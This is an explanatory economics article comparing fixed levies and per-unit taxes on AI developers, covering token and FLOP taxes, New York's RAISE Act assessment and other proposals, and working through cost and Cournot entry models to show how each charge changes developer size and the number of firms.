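# Fixed and per-unit taxes on AI risk and their effect on market entry

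## What are fixed and per-unit taxes on AI risk, and why might they affect entry?

A tax on AI risk is a charge a government puts on AI developers because their systems can harm people who neither build them nor pay to use them. A fixed tax, such as an annual licence fee or a fee for each training run, does not change with how much a developer sells. A per-unit tax rises with each unit of a measured quantity, such as the amount of text a model handles or the computing used to build it.

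A government could raise the same total from a fixed tax or a per-unit tax, but the choice matters for competition because the two may leave a market with different numbers of developers. The OECD's *Barriers to Entry* (2006), a collection of papers on competition policy, defines entry as the appearance of a new producer in a market. Delaying entry matters as well as preventing it, since buyers may pay higher prices in the meantime. A rule that keeps some firms out can still be worth keeping. The OECD's example is safety regulation for hauling nuclear waste, which makes that business harder to enter but which few people would want to drop.

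### Harm to outsiders and the corrective tax

Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality, or external harm. For example, a developer might sell access to a model that is good at finding flaws in software. A criminal could subscribe, use the model to break into a hospital's computers, and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. The developer keeps the subscription fee, while the hospital, which had no part in the sale, bears the cost. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) count direct losses, legal burdens, and the price of insurance and better defences among the costs of such attacks. Since these costs fall mainly on victims, the developer has too little financial reason to test the model longer or screen its customers more carefully.

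Arthur Pigou, a British economist, argued in 1920 that a tax could correct this kind of mismatch by making a firm pay for the harm it had been leaving others to bear. Such a tax is called a Pigouvian, or corrective, tax. The textbook rate equals the marginal external damage, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of the activity. In an invented example, if every thousand hours of use adds an average of $5 to the losses of hacking victims, a tax of $5 per thousand hours makes the developer count that loss among its own costs. Faivre and Cen write that the developer might then cut back the taxed activity, switch to a less harmful way of doing the same thing, or raise its prices. A price rise can also reduce the harm, because customers buy less of the harmful activity when it costs more.

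The right tax rate is hard to set because nobody can say in advance which of a model's abilities criminals will exploit, and Faivre and Cen regard estimates of catastrophic harm as even more speculative. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, an economics blog post, accepts Pigou's rule but argues that the best tax rate on computing is negative, meaning a subsidy. That would be correct if computing brings outsiders more benefit than harm. This is a fair objection to taxing all computing, but a weaker one to taxing only the uses or models that do the damage.

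Pigou's rule fits most easily where harm grows with use, as in the hacking example. But some harm may not depend on use, and Faivre and Cen mention risks tied to training a large model, regardless of how many people later use it. For such a risk, a flat charge per model or per developer could also be corrective, because it would put a price on the decision to build the model at all.

### Training, use, tokens and FLOP

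A company that offers a large language model uses its computers first to train the model and then to run it for customers. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes training as tuning the model's parameters, often billions or trillions of numbers, until they capture the statistical regularities of language. For the largest models, this takes months of continuous running. The trained model then applies those parameters to new text to predict what comes next, which engineers call inference. Customers pay for inference, so the developer has to finance the training before it has anything to sell.

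Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Sellers commonly price use by the token, which makes it an obvious unit for a tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define token taxes as surcharges on model use, applied at the point of sale. The term covers both a charge per token and a percentage of the tokens' sales value. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists a token tax as an option for American lawmakers, and Fortune (2026) reported that the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo was willing for his firm to pay 10% on its token usage. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a policy institute, questions whether tax officials could count tokens, asking how anyone would identify a single one.

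Training has its own unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses a standard approximation that training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token of training text. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives rounded figures of 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens for a small model in Meta's Llama 3 family. By that approximation, training the model takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP (6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion). A machine performing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about 23 years to do this, which is why developers run huge numbers of chips at the same time.

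A training-compute tax would charge for each of those operations. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists the FLOP each company uses as one possible base for a Pigouvian tax. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, point out that a tax on training discourages the work that makes models better, while a token tax falls on every user, productive or wasteful. Faivre and Cen add that a token tax misses most upstream development work.

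Whether it is better to tax AI training or use has been in dispute for some time. *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that the danger lies in training ever larger models. It argues that a tax on use mostly discourages harmless uses with small benefits, and may push developers toward bigger models whose answers are valuable enough to sell despite the tax. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, instead accept token taxes on final consumers but oppose taxes on computing, which they compare to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. However, they judge taxes by their effects on revenue and growth. Someone who wants to price external harm may regard slower training as the purpose of the tax.

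### What a developer's costs look like

A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, and average cost is total cost divided by the number of units. An AI developer's main fixed cost is its development outlay, which is everything it spends to build a model before selling any use of it, including experiments and training. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* similarly splits a model's lifetime computing into a one-time amount for training and an amount for serving that is proportional to output. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, describe frontier models as enormously expensive to train but cheap to run for each prompt.

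The table shows a hypothetical developer that spends $1 billion on development and has a marginal cost of $1 per million tokens. Sales are totals over the life of the model.

| Tokens sold | Outlay per million tokens | Marginal cost per million tokens | Average cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | $10.00 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 500 trillion | $2.00 | $1.00 | $3.00 |
| 2 quadrillion | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 |
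| 10 quadrillion | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.10 |

The smallest seller needs a price ten times as high as the largest seller's to break even, although both have the same technology and pay the same for each answer. Most of the drop in the break-even price comes at low volumes. Going from 100 to 500 trillion tokens lowers it by $8 per million tokens, while the last fivefold increase lowers it by only 40 cents.

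Fixed costs are easy to confuse with sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. The OECD gives the example of a university that builds an observatory and then finds that city lights have ruined the view. The university can move the telescope to another campus, so the telescope is a fixed cost but not a sunk one. The dome would cost more to move than to replace, so it is both fixed and sunk. An AI developer's chips are like the telescope, because the developer can sell them or use them for other work. The electricity and salaries spent on a failed training run are sunk, like the dome. So is a licence fee once the developer has paid it, although a developer that quits avoids next year's fee.

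Sunk costs affect entry because the firm already in the market has spent its money and the newcomer has not. Suppose an established developer sells 2 quadrillion tokens at $1.50 per million, and a rival with identical costs is considering entry. The established firm can cut its price to anything above $1 per million and still do better than by closing, because it cannot recover the $1 billion it has already spent. The rival has not yet spent its $1 billion, so entry makes sense only if it expects prices high enough to recover that money. The OECD argues that sunk costs can therefore keep out newcomers that are as efficient as the incumbent, and even some that are more efficient. The threat of a price cut is not always believable, though, because once a newcomer has entered, the incumbent may earn more by accepting the competition than by cutting its price to drive the newcomer out.

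### Efficient size and the number of firms

The Open University defines minimum efficient scale as the output at which long-run average cost first reaches its minimum. The developer in the table has no such output, because its average cost keeps falling toward $1 without reaching it. An economist therefore has to choose a margin and find the output at which average cost comes within that margin of $1. The minimum efficient scale in the table is 10 quadrillion tokens with a margin of 10%, and 2 quadrillion with a margin of 50%. Since the choice of margin is a convention and can change the result fivefold, any single figure for efficient scale means little unless the margin is stated.

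The free-entry number is the largest number of firms that can all cover their costs. It is closely linked to efficient scale. If buyers want 30 quadrillion tokens in total and each developer needs to sell 10 quadrillion to be efficient, the market has room for roughly three developers. If the efficient scale rises to 15 quadrillion, there is room for roughly two. The free-entry number also depends on how hard firms compete on price, because a developer can survive below its efficient scale if prices are high enough. A newcomer also has to consider that entering on a large scale may push down the prices that attracted it.

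At the extreme, this logic leads to a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Some legal scholars and economists fear that AI is becoming one. Goldstein and Salib disagree. They argue that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but matching it six months later is cheap, so many followers can keep competing however much the leaders spend. If they are right, developers have very different fixed costs, and a fixed tax that a frontier developer would barely notice could add substantially to a follower's costs.

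### The first intuition and what complicates it

A fixed tax charges every developer the same sum, while a per-unit tax charges the same amount on each sale. The fixed tax seems more likely to keep out newcomers, because they usually start small and have fewer sales to spread it over. A fixed tax of $100 million on each developer in the table would add $1 to the cost of every million tokens for the smallest and one cent for the largest. A per-unit tax of 5 cents per million tokens would add 5 cents for all of them. Under the per-unit tax, the smallest would pay $5 million in total and the largest $500 million. The developer that sells 2 quadrillion tokens would pay $100 million under either tax.

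It is probably right to start by assuming that a per-unit tax leaves entry alone, since it falls equally on each sale. But the tax can raise prices, and buyers may respond by buying less, which leaves less business for firms to share.

A tax on training compute is nominally a per-unit tax because it rises with every FLOP. But the developer incurs it before making any sales, and it does not grow with sales. In that respect it resembles a fixed tax, except that the developer can reduce it by training less. Training less can make a model more expensive to run, however. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* describes small models that take extra training but are then cheaper to run. This trade-off pays off only above a certain volume of sales, which a tax on training would change.

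A charge can also apply only above a threshold, set by revenue or by the amount of computing used in training. A threshold could exempt every small developer and reverse the first guess, because the levy would fall only on the firms best able to pay it. It could also give a growing developer a reason to stay just below the line, a problem Faivre and Cen raise about cutoffs in general.

Finally, the effect on entry depends on the size of the charge. A fixed levy of $1 million would add 0.1% to a development outlay of $1 billion. Even for the smallest seller in the table, it would add only one cent per million tokens to an average cost of $11, which seems very unlikely to change any firm's decision to enter. For a follower that built its model for $5 million, the same levy would raise the outlay by 20%.

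## Which AI charges are fixed and which are per-unit?

The name of an AI charge is a poor guide to its form. A government can call a payment a fee, an assessment or a tax, and any of these can be a flat sum or can rise with use. It is more reliable to change one thing about a developer at a time and see whether its bill changes. Four questions are enough for most charges:

1. Does the bill rise if the developer sells one more token?
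2. Does it rise if the developer trains with one more FLOP?
3. Does it rise if the developer starts one more training run?
4. Would the developer owe anything merely for existing above a threshold, in a year when it sold nothing and trained nothing?

A yes to the first question means the charge is a per-unit tax on use, a yes to the second means it is a training-compute tax, and a yes to either of the last two means it is a fixed levy. A developer can still reduce its total run fees by starting fewer runs, but it can avoid a charge for existing only by leaving the market or dropping below the threshold.

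If a government used all four at once, a developer's bill would be:

bill = F + (k × runs) + (c × FLOP) + (t × tokens sold)

Here F is the charge for existing, and k, c and t are the rates on runs, computing and sales. Suppose F is $10 million, k is $2 million, c is $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP and t is 5 cents per million tokens. A developer that makes two runs with 10²⁵ FLOP in total and sells 500 trillion tokens owes $49 million ($10 million + $4 million + $10 million + $25 million). If it doubles its sales with no further training, it owes $74 million, because the charge on sales rises by $25 million and the others stay the same.

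The fourth question specifies a year without sales or training because many per-unit taxes also have thresholds. A token tax that exempts small companies is still per-unit, because a company above the threshold owes nothing if it has no sales. The test does not cover the jump in a developer's bill when one more dollar or FLOP puts it over a threshold.

New York has enacted one charge on AI developers, the assessment in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The other charges in the table are proposals. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill in Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a levy payable in company shares, and the investor Mark Cuban proposes a tax per million tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez propose a token tax and also discuss taxing FLOP. The last proposal is a system of tradable, risk-weighted permits for computing.

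| Charge | One more token sold | One more training FLOP | One more run | Existing above a threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act assessment | If shares follow sales | If shares follow computing | If shares follow models | If shares are equal | Law; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Casar bill, H.R. 10044 | Yes | Probably not | No | No | Introduced August 6, 2026 |
| Cuban's tax per million tokens | Yes | No | No | No | Proposal |
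| Irwin, Wu and Barez's token tax | Yes | No | No | No | Academic proposal, 2026 |
| FLOP tax on training only | No | Yes | Only through its FLOP | No | Under academic discussion |
| FLOP tax on all computing | Yes | Yes | Only through its FLOP | No | Under academic discussion |
| Risk-weighted permits for training | No | Yes | Only through its FLOP | No | Proposal |
| Sanders' equity levy | Only through the value of the shares | Only through the value of the shares | Only through the value of the shares | Yes, in shares | Proposal |

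### New York's assessment

Gov. Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that rewrote it, according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. That is roughly 140 times the computing for the small Llama 3 model described earlier.

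Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue can come from any business, so a retailer that trained a frontier model for its own use could qualify. A new lab owned by a large company would qualify from the start, while an independent lab with the same model and sales might not.

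Only large frontier developers pay the assessment under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share. The state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) bills them "in pro rata shares" for the direct and indirect costs of administering the act.

Pro rata means in proportion, but section 1428 has no formula defining what the charge is proportional to. It also sets no dollar amount or cap. DFS has broad power to make rules under the act, so it can supply these details by regulation. Until it does, nobody can classify the charge as fixed or per-unit from the statute alone.

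Whether the office's cost is split equally or by revenue could matter a great deal to a smaller developer. Suppose the office costs $20 million a year and the five large developers that fund it have combined revenue of $100 billion (both figures are invented). With equal shares, each pays $4 million. If shares follow revenue, each pays 0.02% of its revenue, so a developer with $40 billion owes $8 million and one with $1 billion owes $200,000, a twentieth of its equal share.

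Even if shares follow revenue, the assessment would differ from an ordinary sales tax because the developers together have to cover a set budget. When one developer sells more, its share grows, but so does the total revenue over which DFS spreads the cost. If B is the budget, R is the developers' combined revenue and s is one developer's share of R, an extra dollar of revenue adds (B ÷ R) × (1 − s) to that developer's bill. For the developer with $40 billion in revenue, another $1 million adds about $120, whereas a plain 0.02% tax would add $200. If only one developer qualified, it would owe the full $20 million whatever it sold, so the charge would be entirely fixed.

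Unlike a normal licence fee, each developer's share of the budget also depends on how many other developers there are. With equal shares, a sixth developer would lower everyone's payment from $4 million to about $3.3 million, provided the office's costs stayed the same. If one of the original five left, the other four would pay $5 million each.

DFS has combined both approaches before, in its charges on virtual-currency companies. According to Mondaq, a legal-news site, one part of the assessment depends on the value of a company's transactions and of the assets it holds in custody. DFS then divides the remaining operating cost equally among the licensees. A similar rule for AI would combine a fixed levy with a per-unit tax. Section 1428 does not require DFS to use that method, however, and equal shares might be simpler if only a handful of developers qualify.

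Penalties are separate because a developer that obeys the law never pays them. DFS's oversight office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its disclosure or correct false information, and can also collect an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. For certain other violations, such as failing to report an incident, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

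Compliance costs are a better candidate for a hidden fixed charge. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and normally send the state a summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months. Frontier developers of any size must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. None of this work grows with the number of tokens sold. The plan therefore resembles an annual levy, and the transparency report resembles a fee per model, although the money goes to staff and outside evaluators instead of the state. A frontier developer with revenue under $500 million is exempt from the assessment but must still publish transparency reports.

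The office that will collect the assessment is new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. The office opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The assessment may not survive in its current form, because President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and DWT considers New York's law a possible prime target.

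### Taxes on tokens and transactions

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would put an annual excise tax on covered companies that develop, modify or sell access to qualifying foundation models, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. Casar introduced the bill with Reps. Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, and it went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means.

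Each company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger. The token amount is a percentage of the fair market value of the tokens processed. The transaction amount is a percentage of what customers pay for AI services and of certain dealings with related companies. Including those dealings makes it harder for a developer to reduce what it owes by selling cheaply to its own affiliate.

The rates are 2% for tokens and 3% for transactions while unemployment is at or below 5%, and both rise when unemployment is higher. The bill measures unemployment with U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the usual count of the unemployed. Tying the rates to unemployment does not change the form of the tax, because no single developer controls unemployment. But a company deciding whether to build a model cannot know what rate it will pay when it starts selling.

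If V is the market value of the tokens processed and R is the revenue from AI services, and if there are no related-party dealings, then at the starting rates the tax is:

tax = the larger of 0.02 × V and 0.03 × R

A developer that sells all its tokens at market price has V equal to R, so it pays 3% of revenue. It owes the token amount instead only when V is more than one and a half times R, which could happen if it gives away a lot of use. For example, a company with $1 billion in revenue from full-price customers owes $30 million. If it also serves free users with tokens worth $1 billion, and those tokens count toward V, it owes $40 million. The first $500 million of free use adds nothing to the bill, and each further dollar's worth adds two cents.

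As a result, the tax could take a large share of revenue from a company that offers free service to enter the market. With $10 million in revenue and $100 million worth of tokens processed, the company would owe $2 million, or 20% of revenue. This may rarely happen, because the sponsors describe the bill as a tax on large AI companies. But a subsidiary or a heavily funded newcomer could be large by some measures and still have little revenue.

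The bill clearly imposes a per-unit tax on use. If "processed" tokens included the trillions that models process in training, the token amount would also be partly a tax on training. That reading seems unlikely, since the bill's official purpose is to tax token "usage" and it would be hard to put a market value on text that a developer feeds to its own model.

Cuban's tax would be charged on the number of tokens rather than their value. Supporters of "a token tax" could want either kind. Both are per-unit taxes, but they fall differently on cheap and expensive models. Suppose the charge is 10 cents per million tokens, an invented rate. It takes 20% of the price of a model that sells at 50 cents per million and 0.5% of the price of one that sells at $20. A 3% tax on value takes 3% of both. If token prices fall, a charge per token also takes a larger share of the price unless lawmakers keep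 cutting the rate.

Another weakness of counting tokens is that developers decide how their models split text, so the same paragraph may come to 100 tokens in one model and 130 in another. A developer could owe less under a per-token tax by using longer tokens, without changing what its customers receive. Longer tokens would not reduce what it owes under a tax on value unless it also cut its prices.

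### Charges on computing

A FLOP tax falls on sales as well as training unless it is limited to training compute. By a common approximation, training a model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, and running it takes about two. A model has therefore used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the small Llama 3 model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that point comes at 45 trillion. A tax on all FLOP would therefore fall mostly on training for a model that few people use and mostly on use for a popular one.

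Tradable permits also put a price on computing. A government issues a limited number of permits, each good for a certain amount of computing, and developers buy and sell them. With risk weights, a FLOP used for a more dangerous kind of model uses up more of a permit. If permits trade at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs $100 million worth of permits at a weight of one and $200 million at a weight of two.

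Tradable permits are a per-unit charge even when the government gives them away. A developer that received $100 million worth for free still gives up $100 million by using them, because it could have sold them. However, the four questions don't cover a difference that matters for entry. If established developers get free permits and newcomers have to buy theirs, both face the same price for one more FLOP, but the established developers have also received $100 million worth of permits for free. Auctioning the permits would avoid this. Giving newcomers free permits on the same terms would too, although a regulator would then have to decide who counts as a serious entrant.

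### Equity levies and licence fees

Sanders' levy fits the four questions less well. A developer that must hand over a set fraction of its shares owes the same number however many tokens it sells. But the shares are worth more if investors expect higher profits, so the levy behaves more like a claim on future profit than a flat fee.

A claim on future profit is harmless to entry only if investors first get back what they spent on development, so that a company that makes no profit gives up nothing. If investors put $1 billion into a model and the government takes 10% of the shares without paying for them, the model has to earn about $1.11 billion above its running costs before the investors recover their money ($1 billion ÷ 0.9). Newcomers would not face this cost if the government took shares only from companies that already existed, unless they expected it to do so again.

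The answers to the same questions would determine the form of any licence or user fee that Congress attached to the frontier-safety bills of late 2026 (FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI). A fee for each model that a regulator reviews would be fixed with respect to sales, like an annual licence fee, but it would rise with the number of models. If the regulator billed for its examiners' hours, developers with complicated models would pay more, and the fee might loosely follow training compute.

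### What the charges are for

New York's assessment has the clearest legal connection to catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including those in which a model helps with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons or escapes its developer's control. The assessment pays for oversight, and its total depends on the office's expenses rather than the expected harm, so it is not a corrective tax. Unless DFS includes risk in its formula, a careless developer will pay the same as a careful one of the same size.

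The tax in Casar's bill would fund a new Work Protection Administration to create jobs that offset AI layoffs, according to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Fortune lists housing construction, infrastructure, and child and elder care among the uses of the money. The sponsors also want to offset a tax break that they believe companies get for automating jobs. That part resembles a corrective tax, but it corrects the treatment of workers and doesn't address cyberattacks or loss of control.

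The case for token taxes rests mostly on economics and revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez argue mainly from AI's economic effects, and Korinek and Lockwood judge token taxes by revenue and growth. A flat rate per million tokens, such as Cuban's, would also be a crude way to price danger, because it charges the same rate for a cake recipe as for working attack code. Sanders' levy would give the public part of the companies' value, so it is also a revenue measure. Of all the charges in the table, only the risk-weighted permits are designed to vary with danger, and their accuracy would depend on how well the regulator can set the weights.

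A tax costs a newcomer the same amount whatever its purpose. If one government charges 3% of sales to pay for retraining and another charges 3% of sales to discourage misuse, a developer would owe the same tax on the same sales in either market. Evidence on how a jobs tax affects entry therefore also applies to a risk tax with the same base, rate and exemptions.

A charge's purpose can still affect entry indirectly, because it influences how lawmakers design the charge. A jobs tax may rise in a recession, when newcomers already find it hard to raise money, even if AI has become no more dangerous. A law about catastrophes may exempt every developer below 10²⁶ operations. A government could also make entry easier by spending the receipts on computing for small laboratories, whether the money came from a fixed levy or a per-unit tax.

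## How does each tax change the efficient size of a developer and the number that can survive?

Efficient size comes first, because the number of developers a market can hold depends on it. Suppose that making q units of output costs a firm

cost = F + cq + dq²

Here F is the development outlay, c is the running cost of each unit, and the last term makes growth increasingly expensive. A developer might face rising costs of this kind because it uses up the cheapest electricity and the best data-centre sites first. Average cost is (F ÷ q) + c + dq. As the firm grows, the first part shrinks and the last part swells, and average cost is lowest where they are equal:

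efficient scale = √(F ÷ d)

With F = 100 and d = 1, efficient scale is 10 units. A fixed levy L adds to F, so efficient scale becomes √((F + L) ÷ d), and a levy of 44 raises it from 10 units to 12. A per-unit tax t raises average cost by t at every size, so efficient scale stays at 10. Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, made this point about corrective taxes generally and used it to argue for adding a lump-sum charge or subsidy to the per-unit tax.

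The model has many small firms that take the market price as given. New firms enter until the price falls to the lowest average cost. Suppose c is 10 and buyers want 750 − 15P units at price P. Then a fixed levy of 44 and a per-unit tax of 4 each raise the price by the same amount, but they leave different numbers of firms.

| | No charge | Per-unit tax of 4 | Levy of 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 30 | 34 | 34 |
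| Total sales | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Sales per firm | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Number of firms | 30 | 24 | 20 |
| Revenue for the government | 0 | 960 | 880 |

Either tax drives out six firms because customers buy less at the higher price. The fixed tax drives out four more because each remaining firm has to be larger, and it also brings in less revenue.

This result assumes that the taxed quantity grows in proportion to output. Kohn's *The rate of emission and the optimal scale of the polluting firm* considers factories whose pollution per unit of output falls and then rises as they grow. A constant tax per unit of pollution doesn't change their efficient scale if pollution per unit of output and average cost are lowest at the same output, but otherwise it can. For example, suppose a government taxed each cyberattack that criminals carried out with a developer's model, and that any new model led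 to 20 attacks however few customers it had, plus one for each unit sold. A tax of 2.2 per attack would then add 2.2 to the cost of each unit and 44 to the cost of being in the market. Efficient scale would rise to 12, as it does with the levy.

### When average cost never stops falling

The AI developer described earlier, with its outlay of $1 billion and running costs of $1 per million tokens, has no dq² term, so its efficient scale depends on the chosen margin. If m is the margin as a fraction of running cost, average cost comes within m of its floor once F ÷ q has fallen to m × c:

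efficient scale = F ÷ (m × c)

A levy of L raises a developer's efficient scale from F ÷ (m × c) to (F + L) ÷ (m × c), and a per-unit tax of t lowers it to F ÷ (m × (c + t)). With a margin of 10%, a levy of $100 million raises the developer's efficient scale from 10 to 11 quadrillion tokens, and a tax of 5 cents per million tokens lowers it to about 9.5 quadrillion.

The drop to 9.5 quadrillion means very little because it comes from defining the margin as a percentage. The per-unit tax raises the floor from $1.00 to $1.05, which widens the 10% margin from 10 cents to 10.5 cents. If the margin were always 10 cents, efficient scale would be 10 quadrillion with or without the per-unit tax, but the fixed levy would still raise it to 11 quadrillion.

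The per-unit tax leaves a small developer's cost disadvantage unchanged, while the fixed levy increases it. Without any charge, a developer that sells 2 quadrillion tokens needs a price of $1.50 per million to break even, 40 cents more than the $1.10 needed by one that sells 10 quadrillion. The gap is still 40 cents with the tax but grows to 44 cents with the levy. A 3% tax on the value of sales has nearly the same effect on the gap as the per-unit tax here, because it divides both break-even prices by 0.97 and widens the gap to about 41 cents.

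A wider gap puts small developers at a greater disadvantage, but the number that survive also depends on buyers and on how developers compete, so the model must include both to predict it.

### How many developers can cover their costs

In the Cournot model, the standard model of competition among a few firms, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles at the level that sells the total. This is a reasonable first description of developers that commit to computing capacity in advance and then charge whatever price keeps it in use.

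Let buyers pay a price P = a − bQ when total sales are Q. One developer's profit is

profit = (P − c − t) × q − F − L

If it sells one more unit, it earns the margin P − c − t on that unit, but it also pushes the price down by b on all q units it was already selling. It stops expanding when the gain and the loss are equal, so its margin is bq and its operating profit (profit before the development outlay and the levy) is bq². More developers enter as long as operating profit covers F + L. If fractions of a developer could exist, entry would stop when bq² = F + L, which gives

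sales per developer = √((F + L) ÷ b)

With n identical developers, total sales are nq. Putting that into the price equation gives a − c − t = b(n + 1)q, so the free-entry number is

n = (a − c − t) ÷ √(b(F + L)) − 1

Both taxes reduce n, the number of developers that can survive. The per-unit tax t shrinks the gap between running cost and the most any buyer would pay, while the fixed levy raises the operating profit each developer needs. Only the levy makes the survivors bigger, because sales per developer do not depend on t.

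### A market with five developers

A real market has a whole number of firms, which changes the effect of a small charge. If a − c = 60, b = 1 and F = 90, the formula gives 5.32, so at most five developers can cover their costs.

| Developers | Sales of each | Operating profit of each | Left after the outlay of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.0 | 144.0 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 73.5 | −16.5 |

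To apply these numbers to an AI market, suppose one unit of money is $10 million and one unit of output is 100 trillion tokens, so one unit of price is 10 cents per million tokens. Each of the five developers then spends $900 million on development, sells a quadrillion tokens and makes a profit of $100 million. Running costs are $1 per million tokens, and the price is $2 per million.

A fixed levy can take at most 10 from each developer before the fifth one leaves, so it raises at most 50 in total ($500 million). Under a per-unit tax, each of the five has an operating profit of (60 − t)² ÷ 36, which stays above 90 until t reaches about 3.08, or 31 cents per million tokens. At that rate, they sell 47.4 units together and pay about 146 in tax ($1.46 billion), nearly three times the most that the levy can raise.

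The difference arises because buyers pay most of a per-unit tax. A levy does not change what a developer earns from selling one more unit, so as long as all five developers stay, the price does not change and they pay the whole levy out of profit. A per-unit tax raises the cost of supplying each unit, and with five developers the price rises by five-sixths of the tax, or 2.57 out of 3.08. Buyers therefore pay about 122 of the 146 in tax. The developers pay the remaining 24 and lose another 26 in profit on sales that no longer happen, for a total loss of 50, the same as under the levy.

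When charges are small, a per-unit tax raises (n + 1) ÷ 2 times as much revenue as a fixed levy that reduces profit by the same amount, where n is the number of developers. With five developers the ratio is three, because a small per-unit tax reduces each developer's profit by a third of the tax it pays. With a single developer the ratio is one, so the per-unit tax has no advantage.

Larger charges can eliminate the advantage even in a market that began with five developers. The next table shows the most revenue each charge can raise while a given number of developers remains.

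| Developers remaining | Levy | Per-unit tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 146 |
| 4 | 216 | 477 |
| 3 | 405 | 628 |
| 2 | 620 | 600 |
| 1 | 810 | 449 |

Once only one or two developers remain, each earns a large profit that a fixed tax can take without discouraging sales, while a high per-unit tax drives buyers away. The case for the per-unit tax as the gentler option is therefore strongest when the tax is modest and the market has several developers. A government that expected a monopoly would have little reason to prefer a per-unit tax on these grounds.

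The levy affects buyers all at once, when a developer leaves. With a levy of 11, the fifth developer leaves, and the remaining four sell 12 units each at a price that is 2 higher. Buyers pay 96 more for those 48 units, while the government collects 44. Each remaining developer makes a profit of 43 after paying the levy, up from 10 before there was any levy, so an established developer that was sure of being among the four could reasonably support it.

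The size of the levy needed to drive a developer out depends partly on luck. The market supports five developers at any development outlay between 73.5 and 100. A levy of 10 removes nobody if the outlay is 80, because each developer has 20 to spare, but removes one if the outlay is 95. The smooth formula does not show this, and a regulator that did not know developers' costs to within a few percent could not predict whether the levy would remove anyone.

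Losing a developer also does not always harm the economy as a whole. *Tax Evasion in a Cournot Oligopoly with Endogenous Entry* (Goerke, 2016) starts from the well-known finding that free entry can bring in too many firms, because a new firm ignores the sales it takes from others and repeats the entry cost. In the example, buyers' gains plus developers' profits total 1,300 with five developers and 1,420 with two. But buyers alone do better with five (1,250 against 800), and the model assumes that all five build the same product. If separate developers find different uses for AI, or different ways of making it safe, the repeated spending is less wasteful than the example suggests.

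### Percentages of sales and profits

Several of the proposed charges are percentages, such as the 3% of revenue in Casar's bill. A tax on revenue is a per-unit tax by the test given earlier, but in this market it acts partly like a fixed levy. A developer that keeps 97 cents of each dollar has to cover both its development outlay and its running costs from those 97 cents, so the tax effectively raises both.

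With running costs of 10 ($1 per million tokens), a 3% tax leaves all five developers in place, each making a profit of 6 instead of 10. The fifth would leave if the rate rose above about 7.5%, where the tax would raise 77. That is more than a levy can raise without driving out a developer, but about half of what a charge per token can. The result depends on running costs because a tax on value applies to the whole price, not only the margin.

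Hamilton derives the general formulas in *Tax incidence under oligopoly*. When demand is linear, as it is here, a tax on sales value makes each surviving firm larger, while a per-unit tax doesn't change its size. Hamilton also confirms an earlier result that, for the same revenue per unit sold, a value tax reduces the combined gains of buyers and firms less than a per-unit tax does. In the five-developer market, the weakest developer would prefer a per-token tax, but buyers would prefer a value tax because it increases the price less. A value tax that raises 77 increases the price by 7 cents per million tokens, compared with 13 cents for a per-token tax that raises the same sum.

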